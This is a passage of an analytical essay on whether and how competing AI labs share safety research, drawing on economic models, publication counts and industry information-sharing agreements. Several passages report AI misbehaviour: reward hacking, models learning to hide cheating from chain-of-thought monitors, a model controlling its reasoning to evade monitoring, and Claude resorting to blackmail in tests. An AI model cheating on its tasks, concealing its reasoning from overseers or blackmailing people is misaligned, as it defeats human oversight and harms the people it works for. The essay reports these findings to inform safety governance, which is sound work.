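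The essay shows that the effect can be large even without a rival. A developer chooses a level of capability C, after others have done an amount S of safety work. It avoids catastrophe with probability exp(−C/S). If it succeeds it gets C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without the AI than a catastrophe, and otherwise it gets 0. Its best choice is C = S − k whenever S is greater than k, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

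exp(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is 0, doubling the safety work, S, doubles the capability the developer chooses, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37 percent. If k is 0.5, doubling S from 1 to 2 triples the capability, from 0.5 to 1.5, and that chance falls from 61 to 47 percent.

These results assume that more capability is always worth having, which isn't the case in aviation. Nobody would fly if airplanes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so the first gains in safety led to more crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later gains made each flight much safer, because passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying. A commenter on the essay argued that AI developers were already going nearly as fast as they could, which would leave them little room to respond to safety gains by taking more risk. The author largely agreed, but thought this might change as AI became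 more dangerous. Developers that hold back a finished model for safety reasons have more room to take more risk than developers that release everything.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a related problem, the *dangerous valley*. A partial safety improvement can make a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. This can happen because the developer bears only part of the harm. A bigger improvement would make the system safe enough for its release to benefit society.

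Competition adds a further reason to take risks. In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the *safety-performance tradeoff model*, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains its main results. The model uses a curve showing the best performance a company can get at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company could become safer without losing performance. But it could also use the breakthrough to increase performance, and competition may push it to give up the whole gain in safety.

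The breakthrough reduces risk if companies have reached a *performance boundary*, where further performance is too expensive to be worth pursuing. Companies that care little about safety are probably already there, so even a small improvement makes them safer. More cautious companies are further from the boundary and may use a small improvement entirely to increase performance. Only an improvement big enough to bring them to the boundary is sure to make them safer. The model leaves out that the breakthrough may also help researchers push the boundary outward, which would let companies at the boundary trade some of the added safety for performance.

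Total risk can also rise in this model, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is unlikely in practice. For risk to rise, the improvement would have to work at every level of performance, and the winner would have to emerge in a particular way.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* modeled two states and found such a rise more readily. Each state has a level of knowledge about a new technology, from 1 to 3. In every period it can wait and perhaps learn more, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's utility by its level of enmity, which is below 1.

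In the paper's worked examples, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The next table shows the chance that the whole race ends in disaster if the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
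|---|---|---|
| **22%** | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| **19%** | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| **16%** | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| **10%** | 10.7% | 10.7% |

At an enmity of 0.3 and a risk of 22 percent, both states wait and deploy the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. At 19 percent, the leader deploys the weaker version immediately, and both states would deploy the most powerful one if they were tied. At 16 percent, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. An insight that cuts the risk from 22 to 16 percent therefore makes the race more than four times as dangerous. At an enmity of 0.6, both states already deploy their most powerful versions at 22 percent, so the same insight reduces the total risk.

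A safety insight is therefore sure to help if rivals are already using the most dangerous version they have. If caution is keeping them from using it, the insight can do harm by making that version just safe enough that they start. Sharing a finding with a hostile rival may therefore do more good than sharing it with a friendly one, although in the table the friendlier race is never more dangerous than the hostile one. The sudden jumps are partly a product of the model, because states with only two or three options cannot adjust their caution gradually.

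*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests sometimes waiting to share results until those results would reduce the risk substantially. For example, governments have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians or starting a war by accident, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead too early. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version of a technology safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one.

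Who receives the finding also matters. If the losers of a race can also cause disasters, *Information in risky technology races* recommends paying more attention to the most capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. This advice suits governments and independent researchers better than a company trying to overtake the leader.

### Which findings give away the least

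Some kinds of safety research help a rival compete more than others do. The table sorts five kinds by their likely effects, though individual findings can be exceptions.

| Kind of work | Main benefit for safety | What else the rival may gain | Likely cost to the giver's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | Finding dangers before release | Reassurance, if the tests miss something | Small |
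| **Interpretability** | Detecting deception inside a model | Ideas for better model designs | Usually small |
| **Training methods that make models obey** | Fewer unintended actions | A more useful product | Often large |
| **Misuse filters** | Blocking help with weapons or crime | Permission to release sooner | Small to moderate |
| **Protection of model weights** | Preventing theft of the model | Better protection from spying | Small |

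Unlike other kinds of safety research, evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behavior, can make a developer more cautious if a bad result shows that it has underestimated the danger. This is the opposite of risk compensation. But a good result can create a false sense of security, so whoever shares a test should also explain what it cannot detect.

Interpretability, the study of how a trained model works inside, can accidentally help make models more capable. Guest and colleagues cite researchers who increased the amount of text a model could handle and wrote that this "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Such help probably accounts for a small part of progress in AI capabilities, since many people are already trying to make models more capable.

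Misuse filters and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) add little to what a model can do. Publishing their details may help attackers, so sharing them privately is safer. A developer benefits when its rival's weights are secure, because a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model recklessly. Governments may be less willing to help a hostile state protect its weights, since that would also keep out their own spies.

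Developers could measure some of these differences. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with a measure of their general capability, which accounted for around 70 percent of their performance across tests. If a safety score closely tracks general capability, the test may be measuring capability rather than safety. A method that improves only such scores might give a rival a better product without making it much safer.

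### The commercial value of alignment

Guest and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Customers pay more for a system that does what they ask, so companies have good reason to work on alignment without help from governments or rivals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, taught models to summarize text better and to refuse harmful requests. It also made GPT-4 more useful, which could bring OpenAI more money for training the next model. By this argument, a company that shares an alignment method improves its rivals' products and reduces its own lead.

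One reply is that these methods still prevent accidents and misuse, and that some parts of them have much less commercial value than others. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later to be harmless. When an outside tester posed as an opponent of AI, the early version named leaders in the field and suggested assassinating them. A company could keep private the methods that make its model more helpful and share those that stop it from helping people plan murders. If a finding does both, Guest and colleagues suggest giving it only to people who work on safeguards, though they concede that this makes it harder for others to check and improve.

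Another reply is that rivals would soon discover a profitable method on their own. If so, both e and d are small, and sharing the method changes little. Methods that reduce risk but aren't profitable are more valuable to share, since competitors have less reason to develop them. But d is zero if the rival ignores the finding. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that the loss of usefulness from a measure is an important predictor of whether it is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one. It also argues that capability research can increase the safety budget of a reasonable developer in a hurry. A rival that gets a capability gain along with a safety finding may therefore give up some of that gain to be more cautious.

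*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* suggests that the number of competitors also matters. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. The extra resources can make its arrival more or less dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. A free safety finding resembles extra resources because it saves the rival the work of discovering it.

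### When research benefits rivals anyway

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. A firm's research lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx, where β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. The paper compares how much research the firms do when they set their research levels jointly with how much they do when they set them separately, competing for customers in both cases.

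They do if β is greater than 0.5. A firm's research has two effects on its rival, which gets lower costs but also faces a cheaper competitor. The rival gains overall only when β is above one half. A firm choosing alone ignores that gain and does too little research, whereas firms choosing together take it into account. Below one half the research hurts the rival overall, so joint planning leads to less of it. With one set of values for demand and research costs, the formulas are:

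separate choice: x = 100(2 − β)/(9 − (2 − β)(1 + β))

joint choice: x = 100(1 + β)/(9 − (1 + β)²)

At β = 0.8, each firm does about 17.5 units of research when it chooses alone and 31.3 when the two choose together. At β = 0.2, the figures are 26.3 and 15.9.

In a 1990 correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin explained that spillovers tend to be larger when research is general rather than specific to one product, and when products are standardized. Many safety findings are general and apply to several companies' models, so the spillover β may well be high once others learn of them. Each company then has a reason to let the others pay for the research, and joint funding could produce more of it.

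The comparison with AI has limits. The firms in the model coordinate how much research they do, but the share that reaches the rival is fixed, so the model cannot show whether a company should reveal a secret. Above β = 0.5, joint research also leads the firms to sell more. This benefits buyers of an ordinary product, but with AI it may mean wider use of systems that are still dangerous. The model also leaves out the risk of disasters, which gives an AI developer a reason to help its rival even when the rival gives nothing back.

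### Know-how trading between steelmakers

Some direct competitors reveal secrets to one another. The economist Eric von Hippel studied this practice among American steel mini-mills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988, first published in 1987). From about 40 producers, he chose the four largest and six others at random, then added Quanex, which interviewees had described as unusual. He interviewed managers, mostly by telephone, about what their firms had developed and what they traded, with whom and why. He could check who had invented the major innovations by asking other firms, but he had to rely on the managers' accounts of their trading.

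All ten firms in the original sample said they traded valuable steelmaking know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another firm, who would help unless the information was vital to their own firm's competitive position. Some firms trained rivals' workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The firms kept no formal accounts, but they expected favors in return. A manager at Chaparral, one of the four largest firms, said of plant visits: "If they don't let us in we won't let them in". Quanex did not trade. It claimed that it had nothing to learn from the mini-mills and that secrecy was normal among its real competitors, the makers of specialty steels.

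The engineers sometimes misjudged the value of what they were giving away. One firm earned an extra $140 per ton because it was the only mini-mill that could roll a particular shape. Its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department and apparently ended the firm's advantage.

Von Hippel explained the trading as a prisoner's dilemma. Let R be the value of a piece of know-how to a firm that shares it with a rival, and ΔR the extra value of having it exclusively. Each firm gets 2R if they swap one piece each and R + ΔR if both keep their secrets, so swapping is better for both if R is greater than ΔR. If R is 3 and ΔR is 1, each gets 6 if they swap and 4 if both refuse. A firm that takes without giving gets 7 and leaves its partner with 3, so the trade depends on both expecting to deal with each other again. If ΔR rises to 4,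 each firm gets 7 if both keep their secrets, more than the 6 from swapping, so trading stops.

Aerospace engineers reported that they normally exchanged know-how freely, but stopped before a competition for an important government contract and resumed once someone had won it. AI companies may behave similarly around a major release. If they believe each new model could settle the race, they may never resume sharing.

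Several conditions that helped the steelmakers also exist in AI. The leading companies meet repeatedly, and competent researchers could rediscover many safety findings, given time and money. Von Hippel also suggested that rivals could benefit from sharing information about safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry. But AI know-how can be worth far more than a better furnace roof, and its value is harder to judge. A steelmaker could try a rival's advice at once and see whether it worked, while a method for preventing a rare disaster may appear to work for years before it fails.

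If two developers exchange findings that help them equally, neither gains much on the other, so e is close to zero and sharing is worthwhile even when d is small.

A leader can also share research in exchange for restraint rather than know-how. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two is moderate.

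## What laboratories publish and what they keep back

AI companies publish safety research in papers, blog posts and the reports that accompany new models. Publishing is the most generous way to share a finding, because every rival gets it at once without having to give anything in return.

### Counting the papers

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, as well as a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They then put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

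| Topic | Aim of the work | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhancing human feedback** | Training models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| **Mechanistic interpretability** | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 |
| **Robustness** | Preventing failures on unusual inputs | 10 |
| **Safety evaluations** | Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 |
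| **Power-seeking** | Finding and reducing any tendency to seek power | 3 |
| **Honesty** | Making models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| **Safety by design** | Building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| **Unlearning** | Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| **Model organisms** | Creating simple examples of deceptive AI on which to test remedies | 1 |
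| **Multi-agent safety** | Preventing harm from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| **Control** | Limiting the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 |

The largest category also has the clearest commercial use. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to become much more interested in model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, so they thought these areas might progress slowly without outside funding.

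The first version of the count missed some relevant papers because of a coding error, which the team later corrected. The count also weights minor and major papers equally and leaves out work that companies publish in other forms. For example, it includes no company papers on control, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with a new model, has a section on the subject.

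AI safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, at least 107 had an author at Google DeepMind, 74 at OpenAI and 51 at Anthropic. Interpretability accounted for 657 of the safety papers, control for 9 and model organisms for 5, so the last two topics remained rare at these conferences even as the field grew.

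*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety research that included reliability. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and counted 1,178 as safety or reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias. The study found little work on health care, finance, misinformation or addictive features. Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps because the companies hold the data on how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues recommended giving outside researchers more access to that data.

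Counts of safety papers depend heavily on how safety research is defined. Google (2025) counted more than 300 of its own papers on "AI responsibility and safety topics", nearly four times as many as Delaney and colleagues found for three companies together.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to measure priorities instead of volume. Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, the latest from 2025. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. But a commenter pointed out that the count had skipped a separate website where Anthropic puts many safety posts. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share.

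The second commenter's more basic objection was that the companies publish little of their research on making language models more capable. Suppose two companies each run 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and each publishes 10 of its safety projects. If one also publishes 10 other projects and the other publishes 40, safety makes up 50 percent of the first company's published work and 20 percent of the second's, although their priorities are identical.

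### Sharing at a cost

Some published findings imply that both the publisher and its rivals should give something up. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), researchers used one model to read another's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They were looking for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. This could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs, and a weaker model, GPT-4o, could supervise a stronger one, o3-mini. The researchers then penalized suspicious reasoning during training. A little of this made models more capable and better behaved, but with heavier training they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. A developer that wants to keep its models' reasoning honest therefore has to forgo the short-term gain from penalizing suspicious reasoning.

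That is easier to accept if rivals do the same. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, urging developers to preserve this way of supervising models. They signed as individuals, though, and did not bind their employers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), on why training makes some traits more common in models, makes this limit explicit. It has four authors from Apollo, a testing organization, and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A note says that the broader judgments are those of the Apollo authors and not necessarily those of the others or their institutions.

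Companies also give away tools for testing models. Anthropic released Petri, which automatically probes a model for bad behavior, and Google researchers have used a modified version to study Gemini. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and tested each other's models. A public test can reveal a weakness that the developer did not report. Cheng (2026) observed in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which could help it hide its intentions from a monitor. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because CoTControl, the test that measures it, did not yet exist.

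In October 2026 Google disclosed a mistake of its own. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage of Google's report that Cheng quotes, this was a small run that was not part of any production model. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent. At the start, the model did not mention 11.2 percent of its cheating in its reasoning. By the end, the figure was 36.4 percent. If the total amount of cheating also rose by 26 percent, silent cheating roughly quadrupled:

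1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but two small runs are not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a leading model.

The disclosure helps rivals, who can check their own training for the same error. It also supports OpenAI's warning with evidence from a competitor that had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But it gave critics material to use against Google, and Cheng cited the figures alongside evidence that Gemini models control their reasoning better than OpenAI's do. The subject has become more urgent since the first warnings. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people supervise AI systems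 are weakening.

### Reasons for silence

*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a forum essay, collects accounts from current and former employees of the leading companies. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. The work he had seen mostly concerned practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), but added that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. All three may be right, since they worked on different things.

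Commercial advantage is one reason for secrecy. Besides protecting a better product, a company may want to be ahead of its rivals when regulators start to demand better safeguards. In a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the self-driving car industry and found that companies withheld crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. One interviewee said, "The data is the new gold." The steelmakers whom von Hippel studied shared more freely, but the improvements they traded rarely decided who stayed in business.

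Disclosing a danger can also create legal exposure, because it shows a court or regulator what the company knew. But hiding the danger can cost more if the facts come out. The essay gives the example of General Motors, which knew that its ignition switches could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while a car was moving. The company recalled 2.5 million vehicles about ten years later. It paid $625 million for 399 claims, including 124 deaths, and forfeited $900 million to the US government.

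Fear of embarrassment can also discourage publication. According to the essay, a former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Publishing a solution can be awkward too, if it is so expensive that the company does not use it and critics ask why. When Anthropic reported that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in tests and had contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing, many news articles vilified the model. One commenter thought the press was punishing Anthropic for being open. Another replied that Anthropic had presented the behavior as a desirable feature, but a third quoted the company's report, which called such cases "concerning extremes". Companies also sometimes publish test results late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card, the document that describes a model's abilities,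 limits and safety tests.

Security is the best reason to withhold some findings, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards. A company can still warn its rivals about them, for example through the Frontier Model Forum. Some researchers also worry that a model trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI may learn to misbehave.

Much research probably stays private for more mundane reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and many useful safety measures are small pieces of engineering that no journal would publish. Two Anthropic researchers said the company decided case by case what to publish. One said in 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything.

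The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, placing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and requiring researchers to persuade several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers said that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models, including on safety. One said that it now "cares more about product" than about getting results out to the public.

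The embargo did not specifically target safety research, and former employees may have left because they disliked the company's direction. However, Finke heard a similar complaint from safety researchers at Google DeepMind, who seemed to find it harder than researchers elsewhere to get permission to publish. Yet the company has published a paper of about 100 pages on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence, and Google disclosed its training error after the reported change. The rules may therefore delay and filter publication more than they prevent it.

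### Does secrecy amount to hoarding?

The forum essay calls it *safety hoarding* when a company keeps important safety research to itself for commercial gain. Hoarding could let a rival release a dangerous model that a known technique would have made safer. It also makes several teams solve the same problem. Outside researchers cannot tell which problems the companies have already solved, so they may duplicate secret work, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume the companies are working on it.

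The essay acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal and that innocent explanations may account for most unpublished work. It also suggests two possible benefits of withholding safety research. If companies cannot copy one another's safety research, each has to employ its own experts, who may understand the methods better and apply them more carefully. A rival's embarrassing but harmless failure may also increase public pressure for safety.

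One commenter doubted that companies had a commercial reason to withhold research on catastrophic risks. Customers will pay for a model that does not delete their files, the commenter argued, but have little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of human extinction, since each customer bears only a tiny share of that risk. A company whose finding reduced only catastrophic risk would therefore gain no competitive advantage from it and would lose almost nothing by sharing it. The author replied that the two kinds of risk are hard to separate. A model that secretly uses its owner's computers for its own purposes is a warning sign of catastrophe, but it also disrupts the owner's business and costs it money.

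Both points seem right, and together they suggest that companies have the strongest reason to hide methods that both improve everyday reliability and reduce catastrophic risk. Another commenter gave the example of scalable oversight, which is research on supervising models whose work people cannot easily check. The commenter thought it probably makes up a large part of the companies' safety research and is so useful for building better models that companies would not publish it by default.

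A law could require companies to publish safety research, but the essay warns that they might relabel it as capabilities research or do less of it. It also proposes tax breaks for companies that lose money by publishing, and audits by outsiders who promise confidentiality. Publishing short, rough research notes would be easier and would help when the obstacle is time. Some findings also spread without being published. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tended to "diffuse around informally", much as know-how did among steelmakers. The essay expresses doubt that such talk reaches China.

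### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

In late 2026 two companies withheld research that, if published, could have endangered almost everyone who uses the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They spoke to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks had stayed secret since the summer.

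On December 2 the NSA called for national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand future quantum computers. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that on the same day eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged all organizations to hurry. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on something important but could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, which protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, could be at risk.

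Three days later, the two companies gave a little more detail in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the official American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

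The government may have wanted a pause in cryptography research as well as secrecy. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to halt this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement does not mention such a request. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing these accounts.

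The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), but opposed slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

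The disagreement depends largely on timing. Suppose that replacing the vulnerable codes takes two years. If a hostile state would need three years to find the weaknesses on its own but could steal a working attack from a company next year, a pause protects everyone. If it would find them on its own within a year, a pause mainly deprives defenders of information. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which favors Goldwasser's side, since others with similar models could probably do the same. Even with a pause, protecting the findings that the companies already had would depend on good security.

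Announcing the weaknesses while hiding the methods was a reasonable compromise. It gave organizations a reason to replace their codes, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. But attackers also learned that the mathematics has flaws and roughly which codes to study. Outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the flaws are, so the public has to take the companies' and the government's word that there is no immediate threat. Two rivals found flaws separately, which makes the warning more credible, but the statement does not specify whether they found the same ones.

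### Reading a selective record

Selective publication can mislead even when every published result is true. Suppose a company tests 100 safety methods and 50 work. If it publishes 45 of the successes and 15 of the failures, readers see a success rate of 75 percent, although the true rate is 50 percent. If it instead keeps its 30 most effective methods secret for commercial reasons and publishes the other 70 results, readers see a success rate of only 29 percent. An outsider who does not know why a company withholds results cannot tell whether its published work makes it look safer or less safe than it is.

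A company that withholds its test results can always say that it did so for security or to protect a trade secret, and sometimes this is true. Customers and regulators therefore cannot safely assume that the results were bad, and companies with decent results have less reason to publish them to avoid suspicion. A rule that every developer must publish results from the same tests would remove much of this ambiguity, because a missing result would then need an explanation.

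Published research supports some fairly safe inferences. A company that publishes a method knows about it, but may not use it in its products. Others can repeat an experiment if the company releases the code and the experiment works on models they can use. An admission that hurts the company, such as Google's, is usually more credible than a success story. But the company may not have admitted everything, and one that publishes more failures than its rivals may be looking harder for them.

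A company's publications are weak evidence of which topics it prioritizes or neglects. The cryptography case shows how badly published papers can mislead a reader. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, which uses different mathematics from RSA. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that the NSA's warning came from unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic and had nothing to do with those papers.

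## Private exchange of threats and vulnerabilities between companies

A company that finds a way around a model's safeguards can warn its rivals privately, so they can fix the same weakness before attackers learn of it. This works as long as the rivals keep the warning confidential and send useful warnings in return.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Large American developers exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum still had these six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to a congressional subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members, which matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

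Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees Meserole, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum has the US tax status of a trade association, though it has a policy against lobbying. Its founding announcement, *Our purpose*, also included plans for an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but *Our mission* describes only the director and the members' board. The companies are probably more willing to reveal their weaknesses because they control the Forum. Their control also means that nobody in charge has a strong reason to tell the public if the exchange is working badly.

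### How the 2025 agreement works

At first the Forum arranged warnings case by case. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same for OpenAI's reports on malicious users. In March 2025 it announced a more formal arrangement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the members had signed the agreement, which covers three kinds of information.

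| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerabilities** | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, harmful material planted in training data |
| **Threats** | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | Suspected attackers, their methods, the traces they leave |
| **Capabilities of concern** | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting without human direction |

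A company that finds something in one of these categories can choose whether to send it to the other members. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the Forum, lists the only purposes for which recipients may use it. They may strengthen their safeguards, design safety tests, look for the same flaw in their own systems or train a model to close a known safety gap, but they may not use the information simply to make a better product.

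This restriction makes sharing less risky for the sender, because a rival that obeys it gains little advantage over the sender. But it is hard to enforce, since engineers cannot forget what they have read. The problem is smallest for information about threats, which reveals little about how to build a better model, and greatest for information about capabilities of concern. For example, a company that learns how a rival's model became good at hacking may be able to use that knowledge to improve its own programming assistant.

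The sender also has some legal protection. The Forum says its system keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but it has described these safeguards only in general terms. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to tell one another, and wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to government agencies.

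### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for *dual-use* requests, such as a question about a virus that either a doctor or a terrorist might ask. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

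The Forum's reports contain no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many jailbreaks the members exchanged, whether one company supplied nearly all of them, or how long the others took to fix the flaws. Outsiders also cannot see what a member discovered and decided not to send, and the other members may not know either.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish the number of warnings in each category and how long members typically took to act on them. An auditor who promised confidentiality could also test old jailbreaks on all six companies' models. If a jailbreak that one member reported in January still worked on another's model in June, the exchange would have failed, and readers of the Forum's current reports would have no way to know.

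### The exchange on distillation

Bloomberg independently reported one use of the Forum in April 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* cited people familiar with the matter who said that the three companies were using it to share information about *adversarial distillation*, meaning distillation that breaks a company's terms of service, in this case by Chinese competitors. Sharing could help because a copier who needs a huge number of answers can spread the questions over many accounts at several companies, so that each company sees only part of the pattern. A customer whom one company bans can also move to another.

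Meserole presented distillation to Congress as a security threat. A developer that distills another company's model can copy its abilities without its safeguards. A hostile government could then use those abilities in cyberattacks, and criminals could too if the developer lets anyone download the new model. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much the developer gains from distillation. If a Chinese company could soon have built an equally capable model without copying, stopping the distillation only delays the danger. Users can also strip the safeguards from downloadable models made without distillation.

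The commercial motive is obvious, since a company that spends billions of dollars on a model loses business if a competitor sells a cheap imitation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai refers to the "so-called" risk of adversarial distillation and points out that one announcement about it also included an argument for American limits on AI chip exports to China.

The exchange is therefore both safety cooperation and protection of a shared commercial interest, though sharing information can serve one aim without the other. Stopping a competitor from copying only a model's pleasant writing style would protect sales but hardly anyone's safety. Warning a rival about a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon would protect the public without winning the sender any customers. The report on distillation shows that these companies can work together against an outside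 competitor when doing so serves both safety and profit, but it is weak evidence that they would share the jailbreak as readily.

### Why members free ride

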